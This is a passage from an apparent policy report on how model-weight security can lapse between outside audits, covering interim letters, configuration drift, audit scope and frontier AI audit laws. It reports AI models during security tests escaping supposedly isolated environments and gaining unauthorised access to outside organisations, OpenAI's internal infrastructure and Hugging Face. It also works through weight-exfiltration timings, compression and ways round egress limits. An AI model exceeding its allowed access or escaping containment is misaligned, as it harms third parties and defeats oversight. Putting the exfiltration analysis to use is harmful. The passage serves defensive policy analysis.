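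The PCAOB also permits "benchmarking" for fully automated controls, which lets the auditor carry forward an earlier result after verifying that nobody has changed the control. The company's general controls over software changes and access must be effective, and the auditor must continue to test them. A similar check could cheaply supplement an interim letter about weights. Each quarter, an outside auditor could examine the change history of the few automated controls closest to the weights, without repeating the whole audit. However, the change history would have to be complete, and an insider with enough access might be able to alter it.

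Auditors also have more leverage than most customers. In an audit under *AS 2201*, management must state in writing whether its controls have changed significantly since the date the audit addresses. If management refuses, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. A customer refused an interim letter can switch providers, but may have few alternatives if only a handful of companies offer comparable models.

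Having a rule doesn't guarantee that auditors follow it. The Center for Audit Quality (2017), which represents American audit firms, warned that some auditors of brokers and dealers had not evaluated the period covered by a provider's report and might not adequately address the gap. Customers without audit training could easily make the same mistake.

### Annual affirmations in US defence contracting

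The US defence department also relies on statements from management between assessments, but it attaches legal consequences to them. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme covers how contractors protect sensitive government information. Depending on the contract, the company, an outside organisation or the government assesses the company's security.

Under the rules in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a senior official must affirm after every assessment, and once a year after the company reaches final status, that the company still complies. The official must be responsible for the company's compliance and have the authority to speak for the company. They must give their name and attest that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of" every applicable requirement, on all systems in scope. This is a much broader commitment than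 a statement that management knows of no material changes.

According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), contracting officers will not award or extend a contract that has a CMMC requirement unless the company has a current assessment and has affirmed continuous compliance. Under the contract rule published in the Federal Register (2025), "current" also requires that compliance has not changed, so an unexpired certificate is not enough.

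An affirmation is still the company's own statement. The department verifies that the official has submitted it, but not that it is true. The affirmation can also be almost a year old when someone relies on it, whereas Salesforce signs letters every quarter.

Applying the model to weights is also a problem because of how it treats temporary faults. Under the eCFR rules, assessors count a requirement as met despite a temporary deficiency if the company has a suitable plan and is making progress on the repair. An official who reasoned the same way might affirm compliance while a control was down. That may be reasonable for a security programme as a whole, but a thief could copy the weights before the company finished the repair.

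### What a false statement can cost

Defence contractors have a strong reason to take their affirmations seriously. *CMMC Affirmation Trap* (Chopra, 2026), an article for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a false certification can lead to triple damages and a penalty for each claim under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government. The government does not have to prove intent to deceive. "Reckless disregard" for the truth is enough, so a company could be liable if its official signs without checking or ignores known gaps.

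The law also gives insiders who report false claims 15 to 25 per cent of any money recovered. In December 2025, a machining subcontractor agreed to pay about $421,000 after a former quality control manager sued over its protection of technical drawings. At those percentages, the manager's share would be between about $63,000 and $105,000. An AI company's security engineers would also be well placed to know if management had signed a false letter about weight security.

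The US Department of Justice settled seven cybersecurity cases under the Act in 2025. In one, a contractor agreed to pay $4.6 million over allegations that it had reported a positive security score when its true score was minus 142. According to Chopra, the contractor did not correct the score until three months after receiving a subpoena. In another, a healthcare company paid $11.25 million over alleged false certifications made between 2015 and 2018.

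These cases show that false statements about security can be costly, but also that the law may work slowly. The healthcare settlement came about seven years after the conduct in question ended, while someone who relied on a false statement about weights would need to know within days. The cases are also only indirect evidence about affirmations, because they settled allegations and because the settlements Chopra describes concern certifications, scores and security failures from before CMMC went live in November 2025.

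The False Claims Act protects government money, so it would not ordinarily apply to a letter that an AI company sends to a private customer. The customer might still have a claim for misrepresentation or breach of contract, depending on the letter's wording and the law that applies. The risk of such a claim can make a letter more honest, but a cautious company could also reduce that risk by limiting the letter to what management knows and considers material, which would make it less informative.

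### Letters about model weights

Interim letters are still useful because a careful executive will ask the people who run the controls whether anything has gone wrong before signing, and some lapses will be found only because of those questions. Chopra advises defence contractors to check their compliance before each affirmation and to track staff departures, system migrations and new subcontractors. In the invented example, if such questions raised the share of lapses that management notices from a tenth to a half, the chance of a lapse after a clean letter would fall from 4.5 to 2.6 per cent.

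A named signatory also makes it harder for a company to treat the letter as a formality. If a theft is later discovered, investigators can compare a specific statement with the company's logs and ask the signatory what they knew. The company signs ordinary interim letters, but they do not always name a responsible executive, and the contents Linford & Co suggests do not include that name.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the evidence since. For CMMC's highest level, a company must keep its assessment evidence for six years, together with a hash of each file, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. An AI company could preserve the evidence behind each interim letter in the same way. This would make the evidence harder to rewrite after a theft, though it would not prove that the evidence was accurate at the start.

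No AI company appears to have published an interim letter about its model weights, though the evidence is limited because companies often share such documents privately. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists a SOC 2 Type II report for 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, but its public page shows no interim letter and no separate statement about weights. A customary three-month letter would have covered the period up to 30 September 2026, and OpenAI may have given customers one in confidence. Salesforce also distributes OpenAI's audit materials, and readers of Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page must accept confidentiality terms before seeing them.

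A useful letter about weights would need to cover more than the usual list of material changes. Management would identify every system that held a copy of the weights during the gap period and disclose every lapse in the controls around them, however short. It would also explain how it looked for lapses, so that readers can judge how many it probably missed. A letter that reports no lapses is weak evidence if management only asked its team leaders whether they remembered any problems, and stronger evidence if software checked the controls every hour and management attached the results.

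## How quickly weight security can fail after an audit

A gap of several months after an audit matters because engineers change AI systems constantly, a thief with a fast connection can copy a very large model in one night, and spies often spend months inside a network before anyone notices them.

### How an audited system changes

Configuration drift occurs when a system's settings gradually depart from those its owner approved. It usually comes from small changes that made sense at the time. An engineer might open a network connection to fix an outage and forget to close it, or set up a server from an old template that lacks the latest restrictions. Nobody decides to weaken weight security, so management may have nothing to report in an interim letter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists configuration drift among the fast-changing things that need continuous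 automated monitoring. It warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when it discovered that some training runs had accidentally used its models' written-out reasoning, which it works hard to keep out of training. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), engineers traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other issues that came from "messy code accumulating over time". The company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for various faults. The faults affected what the models learned, and there is no sign that they exposed the weights, but the controls around weights also depend on settings and code that many people change.

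Even a very low error rate makes an error likely over enough changes. Suppose engineers make 500 configuration changes a week, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a path to the weights. The chance of at least one such error is about 5 per cent in the first week and about 81 per cent over the seven and a half months from 31 March to 15 November. These numbers are invented, and careful review of changes would lower the risk.

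Other changes are deliberate and much larger. When a company starts running a model on a new cluster or with another cloud provider, it has to copy the weights onto machines that the last auditor may never have examined. Anthropic is building its own data centres and expanding its use of bare-metal servers, which run without a cloud provider's software layer between the customer and the hardware. On 19 October 2026, it added goals for physical security and platform security to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* because both matter more as this work grows. The target date is July 2027, so an audit of an earlier year would provide little evidence of how well those sites protect weights.

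Each new model also creates new weights to protect, and outsiders may not know the model exists. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026. Until then, a customer could not have asked which systems held the model's weights or whether any audit covered them.

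Staff permissions change as people join, move between teams and take on urgent work. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, now need permissions too. An agent that writes code or runs experiments may have much the same access as an employee, but a company can start thousands of agents in a day. An auditor who checks a company's quarterly reviews of staff access may miss agents that started and stopped between reviews. A malicious employee could also use an agent to hand over the weights, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out.

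Anthropic concluded in early April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cited a new model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the pace of new infrastructure, and internal agents on a scale for which traditional access controls and monitoring "weren't built". It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. An older audit report might therefore understate Anthropic's current security in some respects and overstate it in others.

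Security can also weaken while the company changes nothing, because attackers find new flaws in the software it already uses. *M-Trends 2026*, an annual summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, seven days before a patch came out (Kutscher, 2026). A company could install every patch promptly and still be vulnerable for that week.

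### Test environments that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had reached the internet during security tests in environments that were supposed to be isolated. These failures are relevant here, even though they were not weight thefts, because weight security also depends on barriers between internal machines and the internet. The dates the companies published show how long such a barrier can fail before anyone understands the problem.

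Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes incidents dating back to April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helps run its tests, machines that both companies believed were offline had internet access. Models taking part in hacking exercises then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. No model exfiltrated itself, and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

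Anthropic's staff found the incidents on 23 and 24 July while reviewing 141,006 test runs. They had started the review because OpenAI had disclosed a failure of its own two days earlier. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar, a US congressman, wrote that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. An honest interim letter dated 30 June would not have mentioned that incident, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

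OpenAI had earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. However, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service by 8 July and resumed testing, but models regained internet access the same day. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to uncover the full activity, 54 days after the first access.

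By then, the models had compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's account reports no theft of weights. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. An auditor who visited on 9 July could have confirmed that OpenAI had rebuilt the service and revoked the old credentials, and might still have wrongly concluded that the isolation worked.

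Outsiders can wait even longer to learn of an incident. Transformer reported that OpenAI took at least 10 weeks to disclose a separate incident, in which an unreleased model reached the internet and published its benchmark results. Other controls have been off for longer. Anthropic ran chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Those filters guard against misuse rather than weight theft, but the lapse lasted almost as long as the year an annual audit covers.

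### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy weights over a network is their size divided by the connection speed. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, and 200 days if only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the data centre.

The limit on outgoing data applies whatever technique the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

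If an access control fails for eight hours one night, a thief copying at 1 gigabit per second could take all the weights with more than three hours to spare. Under the daily limit, the thief would get at most 10 gigabytes, or 0.5 per cent of the weights. An auditor who finds such a lapse therefore needs to know how much data could have left that night to judge how serious it was. The limit can also lapse. For example, if an engineer lifts it for a weekend to move files to a new cluster, a thief would have enough time to copy the model.

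The figure of 200 days also depends on what the limit covers. If each machine may send 10 gigabytes a day, 200 machines could together send all 2 terabytes in one day. A data centre that serves customers may need a much higher limit, since *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out each day. If a thief could disguise 400 gigabytes of stolen data as normal output each day, copying the weights would take five days.

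Thieves can also compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that weights could shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief accepts some retraining afterwards. The main tests used small models, so the result for a frontier model is uncertain. A factor of 16 would shorten a 200-day transfer to 12.5 days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes leaks too fast for people to stop from those that take days or weeks, which leave time to respond. If a leak takes months or years, the stolen model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. Such a slow leak is less worrying for commercial theft than for misuse, because an outdated model without safeguards can still be dangerous.

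Transfer time covers only the last step of a theft. An outside attacker first has to get into the network and find the weights, which may take much longer than copying them. An insider with access to the machines might skip both steps and carry the weights out on a portable drive, and network limits would not slow that down.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's arrival and detection. Kutscher reports that the median was 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who typically get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant found that long-staying intruders often hide in network-edge devices, which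 typically lack standard monitoring.

These figures probably understate how long the most skilled intruders stay, because they leave out undiscovered intrusions. They also come from many industries, and frontier AI companies may be better or worse than average at detection. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52 per cent of cases.

Dwell time and transfer time together roughly indicate how often a thief would finish before being detected. Brown and colleagues assume the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. A median dwell time of 14 days corresponds to a daily detection chance of about 4.8 per cent, and 122 days to about 0.6 per cent. The table applies these rates to the 2-terabyte model.

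| How the weights leave | Time needed | Chance of finishing undetected if median dwell time is 14 days | Chance if it is 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | more than 99% | more than 99% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 99% | more than 99% |
| 10 gigabytes a day, compressed by a factor of 16 | 12.5 days | 54% | 93% |
| 10 gigabytes a day, uncompressed | 200 days | less than 0.01% | 32% |

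The first two rows are probably too pessimistic, since a sudden transfer of 2 terabytes is easier to notice than an intruder who does nothing conspicuous. But someone would have to notice and stop the transfer within minutes or hours. In the last row, a strict limit on outgoing data would almost always defeat a typical intruder, but a spy with the median espionage dwell time would still succeed about one time in three.

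After discovering an intruder, a company needs its logs to find out what the intruder took. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard retention period for logs and warns that it is too short. If a company with 90 days of logs discovers an intruder 122 days after the break-in, the logs for the first 32 days are gone. If the intruder stayed for 400 days, the first 310 are gone. In either case, the record of a four-hour copy made in the first week would be deleted before anyone knew to look for it, and the company might never learn whether its weights were copied.

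Short log retention also limits what a later audit can recover. If a customer asks for a special audit on 15 November, 90 days of logs go back only to 17 August. If the company's last audited period ended on 31 March, the auditor would have no such logs for the first 138 days after it. Longer retention lets a company check past events when a new concern arises. Anthropic could find its April incident in July because it still had the records of its test runs.

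### When layered defences make up for a lapse

A security engineer could fairly reply that one lapse rarely exposes the weights, because an attacker still has to get past the other defences. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3. If each were down 1 per cent of the time, both would be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. With the four layers of SL4, all four would be down at once for about a third of a second a year.

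Anthropic's incidents offer some support for this reply. The test machines reached the internet, but they were separate from the company's sensitive internal systems, so the failure of one barrier did not expose the weights. Such separation works well when different people manage the barriers, the barriers run on different systems, and no single account can switch off more than one of them.

The calculation is wrong if one cause can defeat several layers at once. Suppose an event that disables all four layers is in progress 0.1 per cent of the time. The weights would then be exposed for almost nine hours a year, compared with a third of a second from independent failures, and that is long enough to copy them at 1 gigabit per second. Kutscher reports, for example, that attackers who reached the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer, could bypass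 the defences inside the virtual machines. An auditor might test the login checks, malware scanner and file permissions on each virtual machine, find that all three work, and still miss that an attacker could bypass them all through the hypervisor.

A mistaken belief can also defeat several layers of defense. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had deliberately run the models without some of their usual safeguards, which it considered safe only if the environment contained the models. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. OpenAI had monitors for its models' reasoning but did not run them on the tests involved in its incident. It has since built network controls meant to stop a single compromised workload or supporting service from opening access to the internet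 or other internal networks on its own.

Even independent layers protect weights poorly if failures last a long time. Suppose two layers each fail once a year, at random and for unrelated reasons. The chance that the two failures overlap is about 0.5 per cent if the company repairs each within a day, but about 43 per cent if each lasts 90 days.

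## Which audits AI companies undergo and which the law requires

An outside auditor can report a failed control only if the audit covers the system where it failed. AI companies have mostly chosen the scope of their own audits. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring yearly outside audits of frontier developers, but those audits do not begin until 2028.

### What the certificates cover

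AI companies get most of their security certificates because business customers want evidence that their prompts and files will be safe. The audits therefore tend to cover the products those customers buy. Google and Microsoft, for example, hold SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for their cloud platforms, with lists of the services covered. These lists don't show whether the audits also cover the clusters on which the companies train their own new models.

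OpenAI's public listing of its SOC 2 report also doesn't show whether the audit covered training clusters and weight storage, because the system description with that information is inside the report. In January 2025, Anthropic announced certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI that does not set a level of protection for weights.

A product audit may still cover one copy of the weights, because the servers that answer customers' questions need a copy to run the model. But the auditor may have tested those servers mainly for how they protect customers' data. A customer who obtains the full report should check whether the system description mentions weight storage and whether any tests concern access to it.

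The companies' safety policies address weight theft. Brundage and colleagues compared four kinds of risk with policies from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, and rated only information security as fully included. But a company can have a policy on weight security without letting outsiders check whether it follows the policy.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessments examined what models could do, and comparatively few examined how companies managed risk. Assessors typically worked under confidential contracts and depended on the company's goodwill for access. Companies often updated their systems without giving assessors access to reassess the risk.

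### Auditing the wrong copy or the wrong system

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen, and two are especially relevant to weight security.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one goes unaudited. Besides its finished model, a frontier developer usually has checkpoints (copies saved during training), research models, preview versions for partners, and versions adapted for particular customers. Sometimes it transfers custom weights to a data centre that a customer controls. A checkpoint from the last week of training may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

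Suppose a company keeps weights in ten places and an auditor examines only the main store. That store has a 0.1 per cent chance of a theft each year, and each of the other nine has a 2 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 17 per cent. The auditor would be right that the main store is very secure, but the other nine places account for more than 99 per cent of the risk.

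The other error is "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its product well but the systems behind it less well. An auditor might confirm that the company requires customers to log in, limits how many requests they can send, and has staff watch for abuse. These controls would not stop a thief who copied the weights from a poorly protected storage system and ran them elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and they think other cases have probably stayed secret.

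To avoid portfolio blindness, auditors need a complete inventory of the copies of the weights, including those the company has lent to partners or forgotten. To avoid boundary mismatch, they need to test storage, training clusters and internal code repositories as well as the product. They need both kinds of evidence because a company could list every copy and still protect storage badly, or protect every listed system well and leave one off the list.

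Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records can help an auditor check the inventory. If a company owns far more computing capacity than its declared projects use, the auditor can ask how the rest is used, and may discover a training run or an internal model that the company did not declare.

A security team might object that a full map of where the weights are would be valuable to a thief. Auditors who hold the map also become targets. Companies can reduce this risk by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on company premises and under strict confidentiality terms. But then fewer people can check the auditors' work later.

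### How far auditors rely on the company's word

Audits of the same systems can also differ in how much the auditors take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this difference. At AAL-1, auditors typically spend a few weeks to a few months on a particular AI system. Their evidence about the organisation comes from the company's written statements, an organisation chart, selected documents and interviews with key staff.

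An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months. Auditors read security documents and records of past incidents, interview staff from several departments, and compare what people do with what the policy requires. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are meant to detect deliberate deception, not yet feasible.

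This difference matters for weights because an auditor who relies on the company's list of copies cannot easily tell whether the list is complete. Auditors at the two lower levels may catch an honest omission, such as a forgotten backup, but are less likely to find a copy that managers deliberately hid.

An audit at one of these levels need not cover weight security. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. That review concerned the risk that a model might undermine the company's work, so it gives no assurance about who could copy the weights.

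### California and New York require disclosure

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law share most of their core requirements. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect model weights. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

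California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains, and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. New York's law also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Neither law requires the yearly compliance audit that Illinois has introduced. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls that audit the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two. A customer in California can read how a company says it protects its weights, but SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to confirm it.

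California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours. But under California's SB 53, unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a spy who copied the weights and used them without causing such harm would not trigger that part of the law.

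### What an auditor would examine in Illinois

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the framework Illinois requires must cover how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The details here come from the engrossed version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted law. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

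The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The law doesn't set a RAND Security Level or any other minimum for protecting weights.

How much an auditor can test therefore depends on what the company promised. If its framework commits it to RAND's 262 controls for SL3, the auditor has a long, specific list to test, but a promise to use appropriate safeguards leaves little to check. Specific promises also raise the risk of an unfavorable audit, so the law could encourage companies to make vague ones.

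Some parts of the law counter the incentive to write a vague framework. Companies must publish their frameworks, so customers and journalists can compare them, and must explain how they take account of national and international standards. The auditor must also assess internal controls, even if the framework barely covers them. How well these rules work won't be clear until companies have published several years of reports.

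The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may prefer a firm known for being easy to work with.

Illinois gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the text does not expressly mention access to systems or staff. An auditor who sees only documents cannot watch a control operate or repeat a check on the live system. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect the weights but make it harder for the auditor to notice later that two records disagree.

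Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Developers may redact what they need to protect their cybersecurity, which would probably include the tests of weight storage. Customers could then learn that the auditor found substantial compliance, but not which systems it examined. The text entitles the state officials to see the report on request, but also with redactions.

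### How old the Illinois evidence could be

The law requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish after the audited period ends. QuesTek's auditor needed 103 days for its SOC 2 report. If an auditor examined a developer's controls for the whole of 2028 and took equally long, and the developer used its full 30 days to publish, the report would appear on 13 May 2029, 133 days after the last day examined.

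The public would then wait another year for the next report, in May 2030. Just before that report appeared, the latest published audit would describe controls only up to 31 December 2028, almost 500 days earlier. Faster auditing or immediate publication would shorten this gap, but under a yearly schedule it would still reach at least a year before each new report.

The first auditors may also have little to examine. Illinois will start requiring developers to write and follow a framework on the same day it starts requiring audits, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would find almost no history under the new law. Developers already subject to California's law will have older frameworks and records, which could help if the auditor reviews them.

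### What Illinois developers must report between audits

Illinois developers must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

As in California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer discovers that a foreign intelligence service copied its model months earlier, and nobody has been hurt, this part of the law does not require a report. It would require one if someone later used the stolen model to injure people, but by then the report could not prevent that harm.

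Without the condition, developers might have to send officials a report of every minor access error, such as an engineer opening the wrong folder and closing it again. But lawmakers could exclude such errors without waiting for an injury, for example by requiring a report whenever someone copies weights out of the company's systems without authorisation.

A short reporting deadline also doesn't help companies detect thefts sooner. Mandiant found that spies in its 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. If a theft happened on the first day of a 122-day intrusion, Illinois might not learn of it until 125 days later, even if the state required reports of every theft.

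Illinois requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. But if the framework already says that the company protects weights in all its data centres, the company could move them to a new site without changing the framework. Someone reading last year's audit report would not learn that the weights were now at a site the auditor had never visited.

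Developers must also send the agency a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries could include a model's attempt to get around its controls, but they are not a general account of whether access controls on the weights worked during the quarter. The public doesn't receive them.

The ban on false statements may protect readers of interim letters more. A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework. The ban would seem to apply to a letter assuring customers that weight controls worked as the framework describes, even if no auditor had checked it. The ban excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who made a serious effort to find lapses and missed one would have a defence.

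Only the attorney general can enforce this law, according to Wilson Sonsini, so customers could not sue under it over a false letter. They would have to persuade the state to act or rely on other law.

### The EU code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats weight theft as a serious incident even if no one is injured. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, to the European AI Office within five days of learning of them. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

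A developer that discovered a quiet theft could therefore have to report it to EU regulators within five days but have no duty to report it in Illinois. Because the EU report goes to regulators, a customer who relied on an old audit would not necessarily hear about the theft.

The American government has also tried a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so an auditor could not use it to compel a company to grant access to a training cluster.

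### The FRONTIER Act would bring audits closer together

A bill before the US Congress would go further than Illinois. Its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of nonpublic weights and to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

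The bill would give this auditor timely access to systems and staff as well as documents, so the auditor could watch controls operate. The federal government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for companies to make vague promises. Those requirements would have to address weight security, but the bill leaves the required level of protection to regulations.

The bill would require each very large developer to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, in addition to the yearly check that it follows its framework. The bill defines very large developers as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

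| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, added for very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Yearly audit of compliance | Yearly audit of compliance | Ongoing assessment of adequacy, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | Public and state officials, with redactions | Public, with redactions; the Commerce Department also gets an unredacted copy | Commerce Department and the developer at the same time; public version with redactions |
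| Weight theft without injury | Not listed as an incident | Report within 72 hours | Same as for large developers |
| An earlier finding stops being valid | No special report | No special report | Verifier reports within seven days |

The seven-day rule addresses the gap between audits. If new information or a material change to a model leads the verifier to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must tell the Commerce Department and the developer within seven days. The verifier must also report if a representation the developer made after an earlier assessment is no longer accurate. The developer then has seven days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.

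The seven-day reporting period starts only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so how soon a problem is reported depends on how quickly the verifier learns of it. The bill lets verifiers see records and systems on request and expects them to monitor the developer continuously, but the seven-day rule does not itself require the developer to tell the verifier about every control lapse. A verifier who asks for access logs once a quarter could learn of an April lapse in July and still report on time.

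Customers might not learn of the problem even then. The developer must publish a redacted version of each regular assessment, but the bill doesn't require this for the special reports. A favourable assessment could stay on the developer's website while the Commerce Department held a newer report that contradicted it. Lawmakers could require the developer to mark the published assessment as no longer valid, which would fix this without revealing any security details.

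A model with weak weight security could also meet the bill's standard for adequate protection. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A verifier could therefore find weaknesses in weight storage and still conclude that a very useful model's benefits outweigh the risk. Readers who want to assess the risk of theft would need the detailed findings as well as the overall conclusion.

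The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a developer's operations. Unauthorised access to weights would count as such an incident, so a reported break-in could lead to a review within weeks, before the next scheduled one. Developers that broke the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation.

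### Whether the bill will pass

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, but its full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

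Legislators disagree mainly about whether the bill should override state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws stand, so a state could require more frequent audits or reports of control lapses even if the federal law did not.

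Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that companies need consistent national rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A single set of rules could make audit reports easier to compare, because auditors would test every developer against the same minimum. But if that minimum were low, the rules could stop a state from fixing a weakness that an incident had exposed.

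If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to introduce it again. The July text gives large developers a year after enactment to hire their first compliance auditor. If Congress passed the same text in 2027, that deadline would fall in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin.

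## Whether audited controls held between audits in other industries

Yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers have barely begun, so nobody can yet measure how often audited controls on model weights fail before the next audit. Companies that handle payment cards have worked under a common security standard since 2004, and assessors check some of them between their yearly validations. Researchers have also tested whether auditors report truthfully when the companies they audit pay them. This matters because a control that an auditor wrongly passed was already failing when the period between audits began.

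### Card companies checked between validations

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets minimum protections for card data. The version in force from 2019 to early 2024 had 252 control requirements, close to the 262 controls in RAND's set for SL3. Companies must keep every control that applies to them in place all year, and they formally validate this once a year. Some also have an assessor do an interim check several months before that validation.

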